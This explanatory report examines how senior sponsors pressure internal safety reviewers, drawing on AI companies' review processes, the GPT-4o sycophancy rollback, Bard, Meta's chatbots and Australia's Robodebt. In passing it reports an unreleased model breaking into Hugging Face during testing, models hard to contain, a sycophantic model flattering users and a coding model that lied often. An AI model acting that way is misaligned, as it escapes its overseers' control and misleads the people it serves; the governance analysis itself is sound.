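# Protecting internal AI safety reviewers from pressure by senior sponsors of risky projects

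## What internal AI safety reviewers do and who can press them

In an AI safety review, an organisation checks its own AI project before the project moves to its next stage. Some employees gather evidence about what the system can do and how it could cause harm. Others, the internal safety reviewers, judge whether the risk is acceptable. Somebody with authority then decides whether to go ahead. The team or committee that gives the organisation's formal safety judgment is called the review body.

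At the companies that build the most capable models, the review follows a written policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and one company piloted such a policy that September. By the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one. Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger protections. Nine of the twelve companies had set conditions for halting deployment, and eight had done so for development. All twelve had included some form of accountability, though the arrangements varied widely.

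### One model, three decisions

OpenAI's model Astra is a convenient example because the company published a fair amount about it during 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out a process in which a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff and then to release to outsiders, with a review before each move. OpenAI made the main decisions about Astra a few months earlier, under older rules, but the questions were much the same.

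OpenAI's review body is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. It works from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and it needs safeguards while still in development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

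The decision to continue training can itself be a safety decision. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused work on Astra and about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and put its largest training run on hold. The company also required a new monitoring system for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token (a small unit of text that a model reads or writes) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, so a safety requirement can be expensive for the person who wants the run finished.

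OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers use the documentation to judge whether the run can continue and under what monitoring, and the executives who control the computing act on that judgment.

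The decision to let staff use a model matters even though nobody outside the company can use it yet. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The new monitoring was not running on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported.

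When a model is meant for staff use, reviewers are mainly concerned with residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company may approve a model for continued development and internal use if that risk is acceptable with a margin for error. The approval requires a written justification of why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform that document. Across the industry, the decision about staff use looks like the least settled of the three, since none of the nine elements that METR lists as recurring in company policies deals specifically with it.

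Public release has the fullest procedure. The Safety Advisory Group first receives a Capabilities Report, with the results of automated tests and anything that should affect their interpretation. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or expert attempts to misuse the model. It also receives a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the protections against each route to harm, how well they work, the remaining risk and the limits of the information.

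Under the Preparedness Framework, the group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose further protections or a different form of release. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision. A board committee oversees these decisions. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could discover unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

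### What a sponsor can press on

Each of these decisions usually has a sponsor, a senior person who wants the project to go ahead and gains from its launch. The sponsor may be a research lead waiting to start a training run, a product head with a deadline, or the chief executive, in which case the sponsor also makes the final decision. Sponsors often believe that their project is safe, and they are often right, so none of this implies bad faith.

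Pressure is anything a sponsor does, or is expected to do, that changes a verdict without adding evidence about the risk. Reminding reviewers that the launch event is on Thursday is pressure, whereas bringing them a new test result is healthy argument. The definition includes expected actions because a reviewer who assumes she will lose a promotion if she objects may soften her objection before anyone has said anything to her.

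The line between evidence and pressure is not always clear. A sponsor may point out that a competitor is about to release something just as dangerous. That alone has no bearing on whether the sponsor's model is safe, but it can affect how much extra risk a release would add to the world, and the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements on that ground. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has released such a system without comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. A sponsor adds evidence by showing that all these conditions are met, but not by merely asserting that the competitor will release its system anyway.

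A reviewer is independent when their career, pay, time and information do not depend on the sponsor. Few internal reviewers are fully independent, since they and the sponsor share an employer. It is more useful to ask where a sponsor in a particular organisation could gain influence over a reviewer. There are four main places.

One way to press reviewers is through their careers, because somebody decides who sits on the review body, who stays on it and what its members earn. OpenAI's leadership appoints members of the company's Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and may reappoint them. Short terms bring in fresh views, but they also mean that each member's place comes up for renewal every year.

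Another is the time allowed. Automated tests are quick, but a laboratory study or a serious attempt to break the safeguards takes longer. If the sponsor has announced a release date before the review begins, reviewers who want a deep dive have to justify a delay. OpenAI asks its reviewers to keep the further actions they recommend as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. The instruction is reasonable, but an impatient sponsor could cite it against them.

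A sponsor can also influence reviewers through the evidence they receive. Reviewers mostly judge reports that other people have compiled. Whoever runs the tests chooses which version of the model to test and how hard to push it, and whoever writes the report chooses which oddities to mention. Evidence can also be missing because nobody collected it. The lack of monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in seems to have been a misjudgement rather than the result of pressure, but either way a reviewer has no alarms to read. OpenAI's reviewers may seek outside expert opinion on the evidence they receive, which gives them at least one source that the project team did not write.

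Finally, a sponsor can keep pushing after the reviewers say no. The sponsor can ask for an override, a decision by someone with authority to go ahead against the reviewers' advice. Less openly, the sponsor can resubmit the project with small changes until the reviewers tire, argue that the policy doesn't cover it, or relabel a release as a limited trial. Even when reviewers have secure jobs, ample time and good data, their honest verdict may therefore have no effect.

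### Who does the reviewing

The large developers have arranged the work differently.

- At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The specialists beneath it are a matter of dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says that its research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.
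- Anthropic, under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides together with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to corporate governance bodies. The February 2025 edition gives as examples the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.
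- Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework sends the assessment of a model, with a recommendation, to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or to their delegates.
- Meta's Frontier AI Framework has research and product teams examine the remaining risk, with reviewers from several disciplines as needed, before a leadership team decides.

The last four entries describe editions from 2025. Companies revise these policies often, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so anyone judging a particular company should begin with the edition now in force. In each of these arrangements, senior executives make the final decision, and they are also the people most likely to be sponsors.

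Organisations that deploy AI without building it face the narrower question of whether a system is safe enough for a particular use on particular people. A hospital typically gives this question to a committee of clinicians, informatics staff and lawyers. A bank usually has a model validation team inside its risk department, separate from the people who built or bought the model. In a public agency, a chief AI officer's staff or a governance board often does the review alongside privacy and procurement officials.

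In organizations that deploy AI, the sponsor might be a head of department who has promised shorter waiting times, or an official who is already counting on the savings. Reviewers there have the added difficulty that much of their evidence comes from the vendor, which also wants the sale.

### Internal audit and outside evaluators

Two other groups do work that people easily confuse with internal review. Internal audit checks a company's risk management and reports to the board instead of to management. An auditor would check whether every model that should have gone to the Safety Advisory Group did, whether the reports were complete, and whether anybody carried out the conditions the group set. She would not normally decide whether Astra is too dangerous to release. Reporting to the board gives her some protection from a sponsor, but she often starts work after the decision has been made.

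Outside evaluators work for other organisations and examine a company's models or safeguards by agreement with it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. A sponsor at OpenAI cannot block a METR employee's promotion, but the company controls what outside evaluators may see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the access as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

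Internal reviewers are usually closest to the project, and they can speak before the decision, when an objection is easiest to act on. But they are also the easiest of the three groups for a sponsor to reach.

### Staff fears in November 2026

The position of these reviewers has become more urgent because the models now awaiting review worry many of the people who work on them. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news outlet Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the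 companies to stop training new models entirely.

Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and employees at more than one company said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. If they are right, the people who receive the reviewers' advice are already discounting it. These accounts come from unnamed sources rather than a survey, so they don't show how common these views are, and a fear about what executives will do is weaker evidence than a case in which they did it.

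In response, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and noted that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security work. The spokesperson also objected to an idea that staff were debating, keeping the strongest models for internal use, and said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That seems correct, and if companies do move that way, the decision to let staff use a model will have much of the importance that the decision to release it publicly has now.

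Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised after the company's stock market debut not to yield to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. That promise covers outside pressure on the company, but a reviewer is more often pressed by a colleague two levels above her who has a launch date to meet and a say in her next appointment.

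## How pressure changes a verdict, with cases from AI companies and a government

Suppose a reviewer summarizes everything she knows about a project in a single risk score, where a higher score means stronger evidence of danger. The scores are noisy, so a safe project sometimes scores high and an unsafe one sometimes scores low. Let the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 for safe projects and 2 for unsafe ones, and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 for both. The reviewer blocks any project that scores above a threshold.

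If she sets the threshold at 1, halfway between the means, she misses the 16% of unsafe projects that score more than one standard deviation below the unsafe mean. She also blocks the 16% of safe projects that score more than one standard deviation above the safe mean.

Now suppose she has learned that objections are bad for her career. She stays honest but wants stronger evidence before she objects, so her threshold gradually rises to 2. She then misses 50% of unsafe projects and blocks only 2% of safe ones.

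A sponsor can do similar damage without threatening the reviewer's career, by cutting the tests she relies on. Some OpenAI employees complained about this when testing of GPT-4o was compressed in 2024. With less testing, safe and unsafe projects are harder to tell apart. If the means for the two groups are only 1 apart and she keeps her threshold at 1, she again misses 50% of unsafe projects and still blocks 16% of safe ones.

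The table applies these rates to 100 projects, of which 20 are unsafe.

| | Threshold 1, full tests | Threshold 2, full tests | Threshold 1, shortened tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe projects approved (of 20) | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Safe projects blocked (of 80) | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 16 | 12 | 23 |
| Unsafe share of all approvals | 4.5% | 11% | 13% |

In this example, career pressure reduces the number of wrong verdicts from 16 to 12. It also makes the reviewer's objections more reliable, since about 85% of the projects she blocks are now unsafe, up from 57%. A sponsor could truthfully report that false alarms have almost stopped, but seven more unsafe projects have gone ahead. The higher threshold does more harm than good if a missed unsafe project is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a needless block, and for the severe harms that frontier developers worry about,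 the ratio is surely far higher. An organisation that grades its reviewers on how often they are right may therefore reward the ones who have given in to pressure.

When tests are shortened, the reviewer must either miss more unsafe projects or block more safe ones. To get back to missing only 16% of unsafe projects, she would have to lower her threshold to 0, which would block 40 of the 80 safe ones. A reviewer who did that would soon come under career pressure as well.

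All these numbers are invented, and the model is much simpler than real reviews. It treats every unsafe project as equally bad, although approving a chatbot that helps to make a weapon is a far worse mistake than approving one that flatters people. It also omits conditional approval, which is common in practice. Sponsors in the model never react, whereas real ones would probably bring riskier projects to a reviewer known to be lenient, and might resubmit projects she rejected. If each resubmission received a fresh, independent score, an unsafe project facing the threshold of 1 would have about a 40% chance of getting through in three attempts. The model also assumes that every project reaches the reviewer and that her verdict is final. If sponsors can skip the review or override it, all 20 unsafe projects can go ahead however good she is.

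A threshold can also shift without pressure from any particular person. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Under that policy, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could force a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. In February 2026 the company dropped its core commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds, which presumably eased the pressure on the people making the calls but also made their findings matter less.

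The cases below became public through leaks, lawsuits, a company's apology and a government inquiry. When a sponsor accepts a reviewer's "no", usually nobody has reason to leak, sue or apologise, so such cases rarely come to light. OpenAI's announcement that it had paused work on Astra is an exception. Reviewers who soften an objection before writing it down also leave little evidence. The cases therefore help show how pressure works, but they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers lose.

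### Skipping the review: GPT-4 in India and GPT-4 Turbo

The simplest way to avoid an unwelcome verdict is to skip the review. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main partner at the time, ran a joint safety committee to approve changes to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's board. In the winter of 2022, he had told the board that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one.

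TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* recounted that the India test was among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman briefly in 2023. The board had other grievances too, and it failed to persuade OpenAI's executives and employees that he should go. The directors couldn't ask what the skipped review would have found because they didn't know it had been skipped, and they seem to have minded not being told at least as much as they minded the test itself.

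More details of the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, emerged in the spring of 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a recorded deposition, Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model nearing release did not need review by the deployment safety board, an internal body. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (TechYes, 2026). The New Yorker had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

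Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, whose opinion Altman had cited. Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and Murati made sure that the board reviewed the model anyway, according to AI Directory. By her account, the attempt to skip the review failed because she checked with Kwon.

Other people at the trial described the episode differently. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness, asked to assume this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct. Tasha McCauley, a former board member, testified that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department before a launch in India, according to SarkariForms, which conflates the two episodes. Murati's version deserves the most weight because she took part in the conversation and made the follow-up call herself.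 But it is one side's account of a private exchange, and she described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

OpenAI's lawyers responded partly by getting a witness to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company, xAI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman told the court Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility. Both sides had much to gain from the argument, and none of it settles whether the legal department ever gave the opinion that Altman described.

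Deciding that a safety rule doesn't apply can have the same effect in public. According to Gallagher, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test, and a week later released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule did not cover a model designed for coding. There may be a reasonable argument for such an exemption, but the sponsor shouldn't be the one to grant it.

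### Discounting the evidence: the sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company's review failed to stop the release.

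The sycophancy came from changes in training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the internal experts who spend time with each model before launch had said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

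OpenAI launched the update, which had good numbers, rather than hold it back because of a feeling. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call". Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The favourable numbers therefore had little bearing on the testers' concerns. In the threshold model's terms, safe and unsafe versions would have scored about the same on OpenAI's metrics, and the testers had no measurement of the difference they had noticed. Similarly, in the Hugging Face break-in, the monitoring that might have raised an alarm wasn't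 running.

There is no sign that a senior person pressured the testers, so it would be a stretch to call this sponsor pressure. But the case shows how easily an objection can be overruled even when nobody is acting badly. An executive who wanted to release the update would only have needed to point to the dashboard. The formal rules also favoured launching. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and a tester's unease about the model's personality didn't carry comparable authority.

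OpenAI responded by changing that rule. It promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before general release. The promise about qualitative evidence matters most, because a sycophancy test will not catch other problems that nobody has thought to measure.

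### Overruling the reviewers: Bard and Meta's chatbots

In early 2023, Google's reviewers stated their view clearly in writing as the company hurried to release Bard, its first public chatbot, after OpenAI's ChatGPT surprised it. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reconstructed the episode from internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers.

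In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red" and became more willing to take risks. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, whose job was to uphold Google's AI principles. Google scored its products for readiness in several categories. Gennai advised that child safety would still need 100%, but that 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness for a launch. She lowered the threshold openly, and that may have been sensible for some categories. The timing suggests that the change was prompted by a competitor's success rather than new evidence about the risk.

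Google then asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third that its scuba advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people viewed the note.

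In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they judged Bard potentially harmful and unfit for release. Gennai overruled them, Bloomberg's sources said. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards and called it an "experiment". Employees said the company's leaders thought this label might make people more forgiving.

Gennai disputes that the decision was hers alone. In her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

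In both accounts, the reviewers said no and the launch went ahead. The accounts differ on who overrode the reviewers, and a review body should keep records that would settle such a question. It also matters whether Gennai gave the senior leaders the reviewers' conclusion along with their list of risks, or only the risks. A list of risks, even one longer than the reviewers wrote, is weaker than a statement that the product isn't ready. If the leaders received the conclusion, they made an informed decision to override it, which they were entitled to do. Otherwise, they may never have known that they were overriding anybody.

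Meta's safety staff had warned that the company's AI companions, chatbots that play a character, were capable of sexual interactions. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg overrode them and approved letting minors use the companions, according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The documents became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general.

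The disagreement was narrower than the headlines suggested, because Zuckerberg and the safety staff seem to have agreed about the harm and differed over parental controls. Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations between chatbots and minors but also rejected parental controls for the feature, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, which drew on the same filing. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would let parents switch the chatbots off.

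Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the state's portrayal was inaccurate and relied on selective information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. The complaint about selection deserves some weight, because a plaintiff picks the documents that help its case. An exchange between two employees about what the boss decided is also secondhand evidence of his reasons.

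The trial also revealed that Meta's own tests had found its chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. That result supports the safety staff's view of the product, but it would count against the decision-makers only if they had it, or could have had it, when they decided. Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026) reported that the jury found Meta had violated consumer protection law. The verdict concerned the platform, so it doesn't settle what Zuckerberg knew about the chatbots.

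A reviewer at Google could conceivably take an objection to someone above Gennai. When the chief executive sponsors the project, as at Meta, only the board is above him, and it would have to learn of the disagreement from someone other than him.

### Threatening the reviewer's career: OpenAI's adult mode

Career pressure is the hardest kind to document, because it works mostly through what people expect. One former Google employee told Bloomberg that managers had routinely discouraged work on fairness in machine learning, objecting that it got in the way of "real work", and that this had affected the employee's performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former researcher at Google, said that people doing ethical AI work "were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". If performance reviews reward shipping, such people will tend to be rated lower for doing their jobs.

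OpenAI's dispute over adult content is less clear-cut. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He told critics that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Ryan Beiermeister, the company's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. She had raised concerns about users' well-being and child safety, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed 'Adult Mode' for alleged discrimination* (2026).

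OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026. According to TechSpot, citing the Wall Street Journal, the stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, and the company said the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister denies the allegation. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* notes that she had been on a leave of absence before the dismissal.

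Outsiders cannot tell whether the executive mistreated a colleague or the company used the complaint as a pretext, so this is not an established case of retaliation. She was also a policy executive, and her opposition to the product was not a formal safety verdict.

But a reviewer deciding whether to object to the next launch knows that a senior colleague opposed a product the chief executive had announced and lost her job within a few months. The reviewer can't see the personnel file. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, she may become less willing to object, and telling staff that the two events were unrelated will reassure only those who already trust the company. An organisation in this position needs someone whom both the reviewers and the accused employee can trust to check the reason for a dismissal.

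### A deployer under pressure: Australia's Robodebt

The fullest record of pressure on internal reviewers comes from Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used a fairly simple automated system to recover welfare overpayments from 2015 to 2019. The reviewers were government lawyers responsible for saying whether the scheme was legal, and the sponsors were officials and ministers looking for savings. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme could compel evidence, and it received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. No AI company has faced a similar investigation of its internal reviews.

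The system compared what people on benefits had reported earning with what their employers had told the tax office. If the figures differed and the recipient did not explain why, it spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the system raised a debt against the recipient. A student who had worked all summer and earned nothing in term could therefore appear to have earned wages all year.

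Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 of them and supply most of the A$1.7 billion that a wider package would save over five years, according to the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which Tasmanian Times reprinted in part. Averaging made that scale possible, so a legal objection to averaging threatened the whole saving.

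In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the law required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Cameron Brown, a former director there, told the robodebt royal commission that the advice was "as definitive as I've ever seen", SBS reported. There is no evidence that his department passed the advice itself to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme. Two officials at Human Services also had reservations about the lack of testing with lawyers and outsiders, but one of them felt time pressure to push the proposal forward, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023).

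Social Services told Human Services that the law would have to change, and in February 2015 Human Services officials passed this warning to ministers. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and consider the necessary legislation. By 3 March the departments had a draft for Cabinet that said no legislation was required and did not mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

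The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the submission. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. In his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison said that he relied on departmental advice and that the departments' assurances to ministers were wrong. Whoever was responsible, the people who could approve the scheme based their decision on a document that no longer included the reviewers' main objection.

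By the end of 2016 Robodebt had become a public scandal, and in January 2017 the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, was looking into it. The lawyers now came under more direct pressure. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reported that one department lawyer, Gladman, told a senior colleague the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to get outside advice from the Australian Government Solicitor. The government did not seek it, and a government lawyer instead wrote heavily qualified advice in-house. The lawyer later spoke of having felt "pressure" to do so, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission found that the 2017 advice was incorrect and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

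The Royal Commission also described a case in which nobody needed to apply pressure. It concluded that the chief counsel of Human Services had held back advice in 2017 that averaging was unlawful, because she expected that senior executives did not want it. The anti-corruption body later concluded that her conduct was not corrupt. If the Royal Commission was right about her reasons, this is an extreme case of the threshold model, because her threshold had risen so high that no evidence would make her object.

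The Ombudsman, who should have been a safeguard, depended on the departments for his evidence. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the response to his first request. When her department answered a second request, she knowingly gave the misleading impression that Human Services had changed its use of averaging enough to resolve the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she had intentionally misled him or attempted to. In April 2017 he concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law, and the government restarted it after having paused it in January.

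In 2018 the outside law firm Clayton Utz prepared advice that would have been catastrophic for the scheme, and the department left it in draft. The head of Social Services said she did not learn of it until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly. Lawyers admitted to the commission that leaving advice in draft was common practice. This practice lets a department avoid answering an objection without having to reject it.

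The government also avoided a court ruling on averaging. In one case, it recalculated a woman's debt from her actual income instead of letting a judge decide. It kept the scheme running for eight months after receiving legal advice in 2019 that averaging was unlawful, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported. In 2021 a court approved a A$1.8 billion settlement with the scheme's victims, slightly more than the original package was supposed to save.

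Several recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would carry over to an AI review with little change. The commission recommended that anyone circulating a budget proposal to ministers or other agencies attach any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. It also recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they decided not to, and that the Australian Government Solicitor sit on the panel that chooses a department's chief counsel. A hospital or public agency buying an AI system could similarly send the reviewers' own report to whoever signs the contract and set a deadline for finalising drafts.

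The anti-corruption body thinks that later reforms to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent the same kind of misconduct. Catherine Holmes, the Royal Commissioner, was less sure that rules could prevent it. She wrote that avoiding another Robodebt would depend on what the politicians in power wanted, "because culture is set from the top down".

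## Keeping sponsors from choosing or paying for their reviewer

Economists ran a large field experiment among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory had always picked and paid its own auditor. They tested a set of rules for protecting auditors from pressure, covering who picks them and whose money pays them, and got good results.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the part of the scheme the economists studied, each plant hired a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the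 same plant for more than three years in a row.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At 24,000 rupees, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. A plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, and one known for leniency could expect more work.

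Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to change these incentives. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers drew an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
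- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

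Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could check auditors' reports in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter (fine particles in the air), and 73% of all their readings fell just below it. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

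The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by more honest firms signing up.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Part of this difference comes from a few extreme readings, and it falls to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because honest reports changed what plants did mainly where they had reason to fear the consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70%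 of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the plant was less than 50% over.

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when a central fund pays them. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. If fees rise but nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can pocket the extra money or take a side payment from the plant.

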